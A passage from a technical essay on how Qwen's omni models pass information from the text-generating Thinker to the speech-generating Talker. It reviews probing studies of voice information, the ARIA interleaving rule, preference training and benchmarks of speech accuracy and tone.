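How well this works depends on how much information about the speaker's voice the hidden states keep. The audio encoder's training data was 90% speech recognition and 10% audio understanding. Training on speech recognition rewards getting the words right regardless of who is speaking, so it does little to make the encoder preserve timbre. The Thinker's layers might then lose more of it. Passing the encoder's output directly to the Talker would avoid that second loss, and the team doesn't explain why it chose hidden states instead. One possible advantage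 is that a hidden state can combine a slice of sound with what the speaker has said so far.

The team also mentions two practical benefits: outside software can edit the text before the Talker speaks it, and developers can set the writing style and the voice style separately.

### Qwen3.5-Omni

The Qwen Team kept the same basic handoff in its next model, Qwen3.5-Omni, introduced in April 2026. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) states that the Talker still receives past text tokens, multimodal representations and the streamed text of the current reply. It also gets its own system prompt, which can describe a voice in words or include codec tokens from a sample of it. The caption of the overview diagram again describes the Talker as receiving "high-level representations directly from Thinker", in almost the same words as before.

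The main change is in how the Talker combines text with sound. The team calls Qwen3-Omni's method dual-track because text and sound run side by side. Text tokens and speech frames come at different rates, and the team blames this mismatch for skipped words, mispronunciations and unclear readings of numbers. Its solution, ARIA (Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment), puts text and speech tokens into a single sequence. For example, the Talker might get a few text tokens, generate a few frames of speech, then get more text.

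ARIA controls the mixture with one rule. Suppose a complete answer has $T$ text tokens and $S$ speech tokens. At any point in the sequence, with $t$ text tokens and $s$ speech tokens so far, the rule requires

$$\frac{s}{t} \le \frac{S}{T}$$

The speech can never be further through the answer than the text. If half the speech is done, at least half the text must already be in the sequence.

The library answer has eight text tokens and, at 80 milliseconds a frame, 25 frames of speech. (The team's speed figures imply that Qwen3.5-Omni uses the same frame length as Qwen3-Omni.) The limit is therefore $25/8$, or 3.125 frames per text token:

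| Newest text token | Most frames allowed before the next one | Sound so far |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 3 | 0.24 s |
| "," | 6 | 0.48 s |
| "the" | 9 | 0.72 s |
| "library" | 12 | 0.96 s |
| "closes" | 15 | 1.20 s |
| "at" | 18 | 1.44 s |
| "six" | 21 | 1.68 s |
| "." | 25 | 2.00 s |

"Six" has to enter the sequence before the nineteenth frame, so at most 1.44 seconds of sound can precede it. It can enter much earlier, because the rule doesn't limit how far the text can run ahead of the speech. All eight tokens could come before any speech.

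The limit adapts to each answer, which helps with languages whose text takes more tokens for the same amount of speech. A fixed pattern, such as one text token for every three frames, would suit some languages better than others. ARIA also does not need a forced aligner, a program that finds when each word in a recording begins.

The rule aligns text and speech only loosely, because it uses the average for the whole answer and some tokens take much longer to say than others. If the speaker rushed the opening and reached "six" after 1.3 seconds, the rule alone wouldn't guarantee that the word had arrived in time. The total length of the speech is also unknown until the Talker finishes, so the team presumably applies the rule when preparing training examples, and the Talker learns to follow the pattern.

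ARIA changes when the Talker gets the text and where the text goes in the sequence. According to the team's description of the Talker's inputs, it doesn't restore the hidden states that Qwen3-Omni dropped. Outsiders can't easily check this because the team released Qwen3.5-Omni through an API, which returns text and speech but not the vectors that pass between the Thinker and the Talker. Experiments on the handoff therefore need Qwen2.5-Omni or Qwen3-Omni.

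## What the passed vectors can tell the Talker

Qwen3-Omni's Talker gets only embeddings for text, and whether it loses anything as a result depends on what counts as information. A property such as sarcasm is *present* in a set of vectors if a reader with unlimited computing power could work it out from them. It is *extractable* if a network of the Talker's size could learn to work it out. The Talker *uses* it if changing the property in the vectors changes the speech. The Talker can use only extractable properties, and it may well ignore some of them.

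### Is the text enough?

Suppose a user asks the model to play a student, and the Thinker generates the line "Great, the library closes at six." The same eight tokens are sarcastic if the student has an essay due at midnight, and sincere if the student works at the front desk and wants to go home.

For the words themselves, the Qwen team's equivalence claim holds, because each embedding identifies its token. The delivery depends on the rest of the conversation. Let $c$ be everything the Thinker has processed up to the current token, and let $D$ be the right delivery, sarcastic or sincere. The Thinker computes its hidden state $h_t$ from $c$ alone, so

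$$I(D;\, h_t \mid c) = 0$$

Once $c$ is known, $h_t$ adds no information about $D$. By the standard definition of information, the hidden states are therefore redundant for a Talker that has the whole conversation.

A Talker that receives only part of the conversation lacks some of the context. If the essay deadline appears only in a system prompt that the Talker doesn't receive, the hidden states for the reply would give it information it couldn't get from its own input text.

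Even with the full conversation, the standard definition ignores the cost of working things out. Yilun Xu and colleagues (2020) dealt with this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their measure depends on a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, which here could be all the networks of the Talker's size. Given an input $X$, a predictor $f$ assigns the correct delivery a probability $f_X(D)$. The uncertainty that remains is the average surprise of the best permitted predictor:

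$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(D \mid X) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f_X(D)\right]$$

The usable information in $X$ is the amount by which $X$ reduces this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to D) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(D) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(D \mid X)$$

As an invented example, suppose half of all such replies are sarcastic, so the uncertainty starts at one bit. The best network of the Talker's size, reading only the text, picks the right delivery 80% of the time and is 80% confident. Its remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits, so the text contains 0.28 bits of usable information. If adding the hidden states raises both figures to 95%, the usable information rises to 0.71 bits. A reader with unlimited computing power would get the full bit from the text alone. A hidden state can therefore help the Talker without containing any information that isn't already in the text.

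Processing can also make information harder to use, since a last-layer state may blur similar words such as "closes" and "shuts".

The benefit of passing hidden states is clearest for words the Talker hasn't received yet. In Qwen2.5-Omni, $h_t$ already encodes the Thinker's probabilities for the next token. A Talker given only the text so far would have to be as good a language model as the Thinker to get the same probabilities.

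Qwen3-Omni's Talker works without this help and has less than a quarter of the active parameters of Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker. It may still produce the right tone, because many conversations make the tone obvious and a small network can learn that people don't sound cheerful about missed deadlines. The equivalence claim is correct about words. For everything else, it is correct only for a model with unlimited capacity and the full text, and it hasn't been tested for a model of the Talker's size.

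### Which hidden states to look at

Probes can measure how well a simple classifier extracts a property from a model's vectors. A probe gives direct evidence about the handoff only if it reads the same layer and positions that the Thinker passes to the Talker.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker receives vectors from the last of the Thinker's 28 layers, at every position. In Qwen3-Omni, it receives them only at media positions, and they probably come from layer 24, halfway through the Thinker's 48 layers. That number comes from the Talker's `accept_hidden_layer` setting in a configuration file on Hugging Face. The file belongs to another developer's checkpoint with the Qwen3-Omni architecture, so it is good but indirect evidence about Qwen's own release.

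A middle layer would be a sensible choice for passing on sound, because several studies find that details of the voice fade in later layers.

### Voice and background sound in Qwen2.5-Omni

The experiment closest to the handoff is in *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses recordings of four speakers saying the same sentences in seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. The researchers averaged each recording's hidden states over the audio positions, then trained a linear probe on three speakers and tested it on the fourth, so the probe couldn't rely on the words or on a familiar voice. Guessing would be right 14% of the time.

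| Where the probe reads | Qwen2-Audio-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer of the audio encoder | 82% | 85% |
| After conversion to the language model's vector size | 79% | 81% |
| First layer of the language model | 79% | 81% |
| Middle layer | 79% | 78% |
| Last layer | 79% | 74% |

Qwen2-Audio is an earlier Qwen model that takes in speech but replies only in text. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the 74% in the last row comes from the layer that the Thinker hands over. That layer therefore contains information about speaking style, and even a linear classifier can extract most of it. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer did no better.

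In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a less encouraging result for the same layer. They probed Qwen2.5-Omni for the speaker's age group, gender and emotion, again averaging over audio positions. Accuracy was high in layers 0 to 6, dropped at layer 7 and ended close to chance. They used text-to-speech recordings, with 100 samples for each category.

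The two studies used different recordings and tested for different properties, and either difference could explain the conflict. Whispering and laughing change the sound drastically, so they may remain detectable after processing that removes subtler signs of age or emotion. Synthetic voices may also express emotion less clearly than human speakers do.

A third study suggests the answer varies by property. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) found that accent, background scene, pitch, loudness and word stress all become harder to read between layers 2 and 11 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. To test pitch, they joined two utterances by the same speaker, shifted their pitches 1.5 to 8 semitones apart and trained a probe to pick the higher one. The probe was right 88.0% of the time at layer 2, where chance is 50%. But when they stretched one word in a recording, a probe could still identify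 that word 96.2% of the time at the last layer, where chance is 25%. Gender and emotion both faded in the other model they probed, Gemma-4 12B, but the paper doesn't list them as fading in Qwen2.5-Omni. That fits Koduru and colleagues' results better than Yang and colleagues'.

Frustration seems hard to detect at any depth. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) covers MiMo-Audio and a model it calls Qwen-2.5, whose layer counts match those of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Probes at the audio positions scored between 0.52 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and scored lower at the last layer than at the middle one. Removing the influence of clip length and 18 measured features raised the scores, but only to between 0.59 and 0.66.

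Information about meaning changes across the layers differently from information about voice. Yang and colleagues also trained probes to recognize spoken commands, such as switching the bathroom lights on or off. Accuracy was low in the early layers, jumped at layer 7 and declined from layer 15. Over layers 7 to 14, the states for a child and an adult asking the same question grew more alike. If the Thinker discards differences between speakers as it extracts the meaning of their requests, its last layer is a poor source of voice information for the Talker.

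### Sounds and ideas in Qwen3-Omni

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, studied the speaking version of Qwen3-Omni at the audio positions, whose hidden states the Thinker passes to the Talker. They used a logit lens rather than a trained probe, applying the Thinker's output head to earlier layers and looking at which words ranked highest.

The top words often described things nobody had said in the recording. For a roar, the top word was "lions". For a clip about a president who had to resign, the lens showed "water" and "gate" at neighbouring positions, along with "scandal", "president" and "Nixon", although the model's transcription of the clip was almost empty. The team tested whether such words came from the sound or the written question by keeping the text fixed and replacing the recording with a different one or with silence.

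If these words reflect what the states contain, the handoff for a spoken question includes both the sound of the question and some of the Thinker's interpretation of it. The Talker could in principle detect from the media states that a topic is serious, without inferring it from a transcript.

The match with the handoff isn't exact, because Fan and colleagues took the best result over layers 17 to 38. That range includes layer 24, but some ideas were most stable well before that layer ("lions" at layer 19) and others after it ("assassination" at layer 30). The ideas also appeared at only 4% to 30% of the audio positions. They could still be available to the Talker, since it gets a separate vector for each position, but averaging the vectors over the recording would dilute them.

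The same team compared each recording with the model's own written description of it, leaving out emotion. On 27 clips where the recording and the description led to different results, the correct speaker role, such as priest, appeared in the hidden states for 24 of the recordings and 19 of the descriptions. This supports the Qwen team's decision to keep hidden states for audio, because even a good description loses information.

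*TAC2* (Bhosale, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2026) probed all 48 layers of the Qwen3-Omni Captioner, a related model with no Talker. It measured each probe's AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Property | Mean AUC, first half of the layers | Mean AUC, last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Relative loudness | 0.79 | 0.87 |
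| Relative pitch | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Word stress | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Accent | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Here the voice becomes easier to read in later layers, the reverse of most results for Qwen2.5-Omni. This is probably because Bhosale and colleagues read the hidden states at positions where the model was about to write the voice property down, so the later layers would have been collecting information about it there. Those are text positions, and Qwen3-Omni doesn't pass hidden states for text. A reply's hidden states can therefore contain a good deal about the user's voice that the Talker never receives through them.

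These probing studies cover the hidden states at reply positions least. Qwen2.5-Omni passes these states to the Talker, but Qwen3-Omni removed them from the handoff. *Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026) predicts sentiment from the last-layer state of the final token in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's Thinker. This state comes from a text position and from the layer used in the handoff, but the study first trained the model for the task, so its results don't show what information the released model's state contains there.

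### Why a successful probe isn't proof of use

A probe learns from labelled examples of one property, while the Talker learns to predict codec tokens. The Talker learns to use the user's tone only if that tone helps predict how the reply sounds in the training data. If the training replies sounded equally friendly whether the user was laughing or crying, the Talker could ignore the difference without making worse predictions, even if a probe could detect it clearly.

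The Thinker itself often fails to use information that probes find in it. When Koduru and colleagues asked the models to describe the tone of each recording, Qwen2-Audio was right 20% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 54%, even though probes could read style slightly more easily from Qwen2-Audio's last layer. Qwen2.5-Omni correctly described 94% of the whispered recordings but only 4% of the confused ones. They attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's higher accuracy to its training to generate speech, but the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that this training was the cause.

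Qwen2.5-Omni identified the stretched word in Peng and colleagues' recordings only 37.1% of the time. Yang and colleagues used child voices to ask the model 70 questions that are risky for a child, such as how to fix a broken lamp. The model adapted its answer to a child in five cases, although its early layers distinguished children from adults well.

Peng and colleagues warn that the gap partly reflects the probes' advantages. The probes were trained on labelled examples and given the start and end points of the relevant parts of each recording, while the model had neither advantage. After the team trained small add-ons to layers 2 to 11, Qwen2.5-Omni's answers on the probed tasks improved by 27.2 percentage points on average, while probe accuracy at the last layer rose by only 11.0 points. The difference suggests, but does not prove, that the model learned to use information it already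 had.

Sarcasm is a particularly hard case. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) generated speech in which the voice contradicts the words, such as "Wow, you're a genius" in a disgusted tone. They asked four models, none of them a Qwen-Omni model, to label the voice and the words separately. For positive words in a disgusted voice, the share of clips with both labels right rounded to zero for every model. The clips explain part of this, since human listeners identified the intended emotion in only 64.6% of a sample. In deeper layers of three of the models, probes read the emotion in the voice less accurately and the sentiment of the words more accurately.

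All these failures are in written answers. The Talker reads the same vectors as the Thinker but with different weights, so it could use a cue that the Thinker can't express in text. Koduru and colleagues studied only text output and call it an open question whether Qwen2.5-Omni uses the user's prosody when it speaks.

Fan and colleagues' activation patching comes closer to testing whether the model uses the information in its vectors. They took clips that Qwen3-Omni answered correctly and reran the model with the sound features set to zero, which made its answers wrong. Then they copied the hidden states at the audio positions from the correct run into the failed one, a band of layers at a time, and let the model finish. The results showed that the Thinker relies on those states for its written answer. The same method could test the Talker by measuring its speech instead.

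### What MiniMind-O tests

*MiniMind-O Technical Report* (Gong, 2026) describes an open Thinker-Talker model with about 0.1 billion parameters and makes a claim about which layer works best for speech. MiniMind-O's Thinker has eight layers, and the Talker gets the hidden state after layer 3. Unlike Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniMind-O doesn't add the token embedding, so the Talker has to get the words from the hidden state itself.

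Gong argues that earlier states contain too little context. The Chinese character 地, for example, is pronounced *de* or *di* depending on the sentence, but its embedding is the same in both cases. Gong also considers the last layer a noisy source of information about sound, because it is trained to predict the next token. Qwen2.5-Omni still passes the last layer to the Talker, with the embedding added.

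To test the speech, Gong transcribed it automatically and measured the transcript's character error rate against the Thinker's text. This works like word error rate but counts characters. Gong reports that taking the state from too deep a layer raised the error rate but gives no figures, so readers can't judge how much the layer matters. The error rate also covers only the words, so a layer could be good for pronunciation but poor for tone, or the reverse.

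Gong does give figures for Talkers of different widths:

| Size of the Talker's vectors | Character error rate, dense model | Character error rate, mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 512 | 17.5% | 12.7% |
| 384 | 27.7% | 32.8% |

The hidden states come from the same kind of Thinker in each case, but the narrower Talkers pronounce the text less accurately. This fits the idea that how much information is usable depends on the network that uses it, but a narrower Talker also has less capacity for generating sound. The widest Talker may also have started training with an advantage, because Gong's code can initialize the Talker with copies of the Thinker's last four layers, but only if the Talker's vectors match the Thinker's size of 768 numbers.

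MiniMind-O gives a plausible argument for using middle layers but reports no measurements comparing them with other layers. Its published tests also don't include a Talker that receives no hidden states, or one that receives hidden states from another conversation.

### An experiment on the Talker

A direct test would keep the words fixed and change only the hidden states. For Qwen2.5-Omni, an experimenter could write two conversations for "Great, the library closes at six", one with the essay deadline (A) and one with the end of a shift (B). The experimenter would force the Thinker to produce this exact reply in both and record its hidden states. The Talker would then get A's prompt vectors, but with B's states in the reply:

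$$v_t' = e(y_t) + h_t^{(B)}$$

The prompt vectors also contain the context, so the experiment needs all four combinations:

| Prompt vectors | Hidden states in the reply | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | normal sarcastic case |
| B | B | normal sincere case |
| A | B | effect of changing only the reply's states |
| B | A | effect of changing only the prompt |

Both prompts should have the same number of tokens, so the reply starts at the same position. The Talker picks codec tokens partly at random, so each combination needs many repetitions. The experimenter would measure each recording's median pitch, pitch range, syllables per second, pause lengths and word error rate against the fixed text. Listeners who don't know the condition could rate how sarcastic each recording sounds.

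Mismatched vectors might disrupt the Talker's speech regardless of what they contain. To test this, a further control would take the reply's states from a third conversation that is also sarcastic. If those states leave the delivery unchanged while B's make it sincere, the Talker is using something related to tone. If both swaps cause the same stumbles and missing words, the Talker is probably just reacting to an unusual combination of vectors.

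Qwen3-Omni allows a simpler version of this experiment because its reply vectors contain no hidden states. An experimenter could record the same question in a cheerful and an anxious voice, match the lengths of the recordings and force the same written reply to both. If the text of the conversation is also the same, the Talker's input differs only in the hidden states at the audio positions, so any consistent change in the speech must come from them. To find out whether the layer matters, the experimenter could train three otherwise identical Talkers, one on states from each of layer 24, the last layer and the audio encoder.

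None of the studies described here includes such a test on either Qwen model. They show that the passed states contain a lot of information about the user's voice and the topic, but not that any of it changes how the Talker speaks. The simpler test on Qwen3-Omni requires only paired recordings and a way to keep the reply the same, with no training or changes to the vectors.

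## What the Talker adds to the text

Even a Talker that ignored every hidden state it received would have to turn the eight tokens of "Yes, the library closes at six" into two seconds of sound. The text determines little of that sound beyond the words. What the Talker adds falls into four kinds:

| Kind | Example | Does it show in a transcript of the speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery, where the text leaves a choice | stress on "six" or on "library" | rarely |
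| Voice | the answer in Chelsie's voice or Ethan's | no |
| Error | "six" missing, or a burst of noise after it | a missing word usually does, noise often doesn't |
| New statement | "...but the side door stays open" | yes, if someone compares it with the reply |

Delivery can change what a listener understands. Stress on "six" corrects a listener who thought the library closed at five, while stress on "library" suggests that another building stays open later. Written text also doesn't always show how to pronounce a word. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) lists three things that speech programs misread: "Wed 1st" read as "wed first", "Polish" pronounced like "polish", and names such as "Buccleuch", whose spelling is a poor guide to their sound. The Thinker's text is the same whether the Talker reads "Wed 1st" correctly, as part of its delivery, or misreads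 it.

Japanese text often leaves the pronunciation unclear, because many characters have several readings. CosyVoice 3, a text-to-speech program, converts these characters to phonetic script before generating speech. Qwen3-Omni has no such step, so its Talker has to work out the readings. When given a sample of an English speaker's voice to imitate in Japanese, Qwen3-Omni had a word error rate of 7.53%, compared with 6.80% for CosyVoice 3.

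### How training shapes the speech

According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team trained Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker in three stages. In the first, speech continuation, the team used a large set of dialogues with spoken replies to train the Talker to predict each next codec token from the context and the speech so far. This teaches it to work through the text in order and to use prosody, emotion and accent that suit the conversation. The team also took steps to stop the Talker from linking voices to rare kinds of text. If only one speaker in the data read out chemical names, for example, the Talker might otherwise switch to that speaker's voice whenever it read one.

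The Talker also learns the faults in the recordings. Mismatches between a transcript and its recording can cause slurred speech or subtle mispronunciations, and a generative model may reproduce background noise at unpredictable moments. The Qwen team blames wrong labels and mispronunciations in its own data for hallucinations, or speech that departs from the text.

The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), was meant to reduce them. For each input $x$, the team paired a good speech sequence $y_w$ with a bad one $y_l$. It ranked the samples by a reward based on word error rate and on how often the pauses at punctuation were wrong. Training then minimizes

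$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$P_\theta$ is the probability under the Talker being trained, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss levels off as the Talker moves away from the copy.

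At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose training then makes every token in a good 100-token recording 10% more likely, and every token in a bad one 10% less likely. The whole good recording becomes about 14,000 times as likely, and the bad one about 38,000 times less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the loss falls to 0.13.

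This reward discourages the Talker from adding new statements. Adding "but the side door stays open" to "I'm sorry, the library has closed" would put six extra words in a six-word sentence, a word error rate of 100%, so that recording should rank below almost any other. The reward doesn't measure most of the delivery, though. A cheerful and a grave reading of the same sentence score the same if the words and pauses are right.

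In the third stage, the team tuned the Talker on particular speakers. In Chinese, four tuned voices scored between 4.46 and 4.51 for naturalness, compared with 4.51 for human recordings. So listeners can't rely on an artificial sound to reveal a mistake.

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* describes four training stages for the Talker. The first used hundreds of millions of pieces of speech data, and the second used better data to reduce the hallucinations caused by noise in the first. The third was DPO on many languages, and the fourth was speaker tuning. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the team based the preference pairs on human annotations, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*. Human annotators can object to an unsuitable tone, which a score based on word errors and pauses doesn't measure.

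Anything the Talker adds to the reply exists only as sound, because the Talker has no text output in either Qwen2.5-Omni or Qwen3-Omni. In the released Qwen2.5-Omni code, the Talker's output head covers only codec tokens, including the markers that start and end speech. The Qwen2.5-Omni report confusingly says that the Talker generates "audio tokens and text tokens". This may refer to the track of text that runs alongside the sound, or to the first training stage, which also used text as a training signal.

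### Word accuracy on a given text

The Qwen team tested both models on Seed-TTS, a test set for text-to-speech programs. Each model gets a text to read and a voice to imitate, and a speech recognizer transcribes the result. The table shows the word error rates of these transcripts. The tuned voices are the four from the third training stage.

| | Chinese | English | Hard sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
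| Qwen2.5-Omni before DPO | 1.70% | 2.72% | 7.97% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni after DPO | 1.42% | 2.33% | 6.54% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, tuned voices | 1.28–1.37% | 1.83–2.13% | 6.43–7.25% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.07% | 1.39% | not reported |
| Human recordings | 1.25% | 2.14% | not reported |

(A second table in the Qwen2.5-Omni report gives 1.30% instead of 1.42% for Chinese after DPO.)

Preference training removed 14% to 18% of the errors on each set, though the training rewarded the same measure that the test uses.

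The human recordings in the last row also produce errors, partly because people misread but probably more because the recognizer transcribes them incorrectly. Qwen3-Omni's English score is better than the human one, but that may be because its speech is easier to transcribe, not because it reads more accurately. Below about 2%, the test can't reliably separate the Talker's mistakes from the recognizer's.

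Scoring with a recognizer can also count correct speech as wrong. If the text contains "5%" and the Talker says it properly, the transcript may read "five percent", which counts as one wrong word and one added word. *MGM-Omni* (2025), which presents another speech model, has GPT-5 write out a spoken version of each text, then compares the transcript with both the original text and the spoken version and keeps the lower error rate.

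Accuracy also varies by language. On a multilingual test set from the company MiniMax, Qwen3-Omni's error rates ranged from 0.7% in Chinese to 4.0% in Russian.

All these tests supply the text that the Talker speaks. The Qwen team says it tested the models this way because suitable assessments were lacking. In a conversation, the Thinker writes the reply, which may include bullet points or formulas unsuited to reading aloud. The Talker also has to handle the user's audio and earlier turns. A low error rate on Seed-TTS doesn't guarantee accuracy under those conditions.

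### Word accuracy in conversation

Two benchmarks have the models write their own replies and then compare the text with the speech. *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on spoken questions, mostly in Chinese. Li and colleagues transcribed each spoken reply, put the text and transcript into the same format and counted the differences. Qwen2.5-Omni had the highest match between speech and text, at 98.83%. Qwen3-Omni scored 97.86%, and MiMo-Audio only 31.61%. Li and colleagues note that transcription errors account for some of the mismatch.

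*VocalBench-zh* (2025) compares the sounds of text and speech in Mandarin, using short factual answers and longer conversational ones. It measures phoneme error rate, which is like word error rate but counts individual speech sounds. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.7%, the best of 14 models. Qwen3-Omni scored 12.2%, while an ordinary chain of a speech recognizer, a language model and a text-to-speech program scored 0.8%.

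Both benchmarks rank Qwen2.5-Omni ahead of Qwen3-Omni, the reverse of their order on Seed-TTS, though the size of the gap differs widely between the two. One possible reason for the ranking is that Qwen3-Omni's replies are longer or harder to read aloud. *VocalBench-zh* reports that several models do much worse on long replies, where they repeat phrases, leave out fragments or stop early. It also reports that advanced models often write lists and formulas. The Qwen team blamed Qwen3-Omni's dual-track input for skipped words.

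The averages don't show which of these happened. A phoneme error rate of 12% could mean that most replies had a few wrong sounds, which listeners might barely notice, or that one reply in eight lost nearly all its speech. Neither benchmark reports how many of the added words formed a meaningful statement.

### When the tone doesn't fit

Li and colleagues also checked the tone of spoken replies in a sample of emotional conversations. Human annotators marked which emotions would suit each reply, and a classifier estimated how strongly the speech expressed them. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 51.7% and Qwen3-Omni 48.3%, the two best results. These scores are averages of the classifier's confidence, not the share of replies with the right tone.

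A reply with suitable words can still be spoken in an unsuitable voice. When the user's words revealed their emotion, Qwen3-Omni's written replies scored slightly higher for empathy than Qwen2.5-Omni's (53.3% against 50.1%), but its speech scored lower. On *VocalBench-zh*, which requires both the words and the tone to show empathy, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.6%, Qwen3-Omni 40.0% and the ordinary chain 40.5%. These results are consistent with the idea that dropping the hidden states for text made Qwen3-Omni's Talker more like a conventional speech program, but the two models differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

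On the same benchmark, the models have little control over their speech when a user requests a specific speed or emotion. Qwen3-Omni clearly leads in following instructions overall, but its lead comes entirely from instructions about content.

None of these scores measures how often the tone contradicts the words. "I'm sorry, the library has already closed" would lose points in either a bright or a flat voice, but only the bright voice might make the apology sound insincere. The earlier experiment with flattering words in a disgusted voice tested whether models recognize such a conflict, not whether they produce one.

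### Skipped and invented words

Studies of text-to-speech programs show in more detail how speech drifts from its text. Several cover Qwen3-TTS, a related model that also generates codec tokens one at a time. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026) ran the smallest version of Qwen3-TTS with ten random seeds and used the worst result. The word error rate was 5.4% on texts under 500 words and 35.2% on texts over 1,500 words. The main failures were skips of at least ten words and stretches of at least 20 wrong or added words. Few spoken replies come close to 1,500 words, which take about ten minutes to say.

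*Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) attributes such failures to an imbalance between two sources of information. One is the text, which determines what should come next. The other is the sound so far, together with what the model learned about speech, which suggests a natural continuation. If the second outweighs the first, the speech can stay fluent but depart from the text. After that, even giving the text more weight may not help, because the model now interprets the text based on the wrong sounds it has already produced.

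Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker seems exposed to this problem in long replies, where it takes in all the text long before it finishes speaking.

The Talker also has to generate an end token to stop speaking. If it doesn't, a two-second answer can run on to the default limit of about 82 seconds. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) looks for this kind of failure in Qwen3-TTS by timing alone. It flags a recording that takes more than one second per word, or more than one and a half times as long as a human recording of the same text. The library answer would have to exceed six seconds to be flagged under the first rule. When two of the researchers listened to 100 flagged recordings and 100 others, they found repeated, skipped or invented words in 54 of the flagged recordings and three of the others. Timing therefore catches most serious failures but also raises many false alarms. It would miss "seven" in place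 of "six", which takes barely longer to say but gives the user the wrong closing time.

The model's uncertainty doesn't reliably signal errors either. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) found that some errors came with high uncertainty about the next token, while in others uncertainty fell as the model went wrong.

### Noise that nothing in the text asked for

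Chen (2026), in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, traced one unwanted sound back to the training data. To teach the Talker a new voice, a developer needs labels, which are the codec tokens the Talker should learn to predict for each recording. Qwen didn't release the encoder it used to make its labels. Chen showed that this encoder behaves like Mimi, an open codec from the research lab Kyutai, and compared two versions of Mimi's software.

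The versions differ at the end of a recording. A frame covers 1,920 audio samples, so the last frame is usually incomplete. Kyutai's version fills it with silence before the neural network starts. The version in the transformers library adds zeros inside the network, at layers where zeros no longer represent silence. On 512 recordings, 99.99% of the two versions' tokens matched before the last frame, but only 5.5% matched within it.

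Chen then fine-tuned the Talker on a Chinese and an English speaker, with about 23 minutes of speech each, and changed only the labels between runs. Each fine-tuned Talker read 40 new sentences per voice, and Chen repeated the training three times for each set of labels. A sentence counted as ending in a burst if its last 80 milliseconds came within 20 decibels of its loudest 80 milliseconds. The table gives character error rates for Chinese and word error rates for English.

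| Labels | Burst at the end, Chinese / English | Error rate, Chinese / English |
|---|---|---|
| transformers, 32-bit, no padding | 49% / 55% | 3.08% / 1.36% |
| transformers, 16-bit, no padding | 44% / 53% | 3.19% / 1.24% |
| Kyutai's version, no padding | 0% / 0.8% | 3.22% / 1.24% |
| Kyutai's version, padded | 0% / 0.3% | 3.11% / 1.16% |
| transformers, 32-bit, padded | 0% / 0% | 3.45% / 1.44% |
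| transformers, 16-bit, padded | 0.3% / 0.3% | 3.45% / 1.24% |

"Padded" means that Chen added silence to the end of each recording before encoding it. This alone removed the bursts. When Chen decoded the faulty labels, about half of them contained a burst, so the Talker had learned to produce the noise about as often as it occurred in its training data.

The sentences and the Thinker were the same in every run, so a Talker can add a sound that has no basis in the text. An automatic transcript may not reveal it, since none of the differences in word accuracy were statistically significant. The bursts occurred in fine-tuned copies, so they aren't evidence of a fault in Qwen's release. The bursts carry no meaning, but if a developer's recordings all ended with the same spoken phrase and the transcripts left it out, the Talker would presumably learn to add that too, though Chen didn't test this.

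Serving software can also cause noise. Chen's references include two bug reports about audio lost where the waveform decoder joins chunks of sound. Each join drops 555 samples, about 23 milliseconds, and one report mentions audible clicks. A developer can check whether the Talker caused a noise by decoding its codec tokens again in one piece.

The fine-tuning changed weights that all voices share, so the preset voices Chelsie and Aiden began to sound like the new speakers. The new English voice stayed stable after typed questions but drifted towards the Chinese speaker after spoken English ones, when its similarity to its answers to typed questions fell from 0.995 to 0.81.

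This drift is relevant to the handoff because Qwen3-Omni's Talker receives hidden states for spoken questions but not for typed ones. It suggests that whether a question is spoken or typed can change the speech, at least after fine-tuning on typed prompts alone. It doesn't show that the Talker responds to any particular feature of the user's voice. To prevent the drift, Chen recommends training on at least two speakers of each gender per language.

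### One reply, many recordings

The Talker normally samples its codec tokens, so the same reply can sound different each time. If $v$ stands for everything that the Thinker passes on and $a_1, \ldots, a_K$ for the codec tokens, the Talker gives each possible recording the probability

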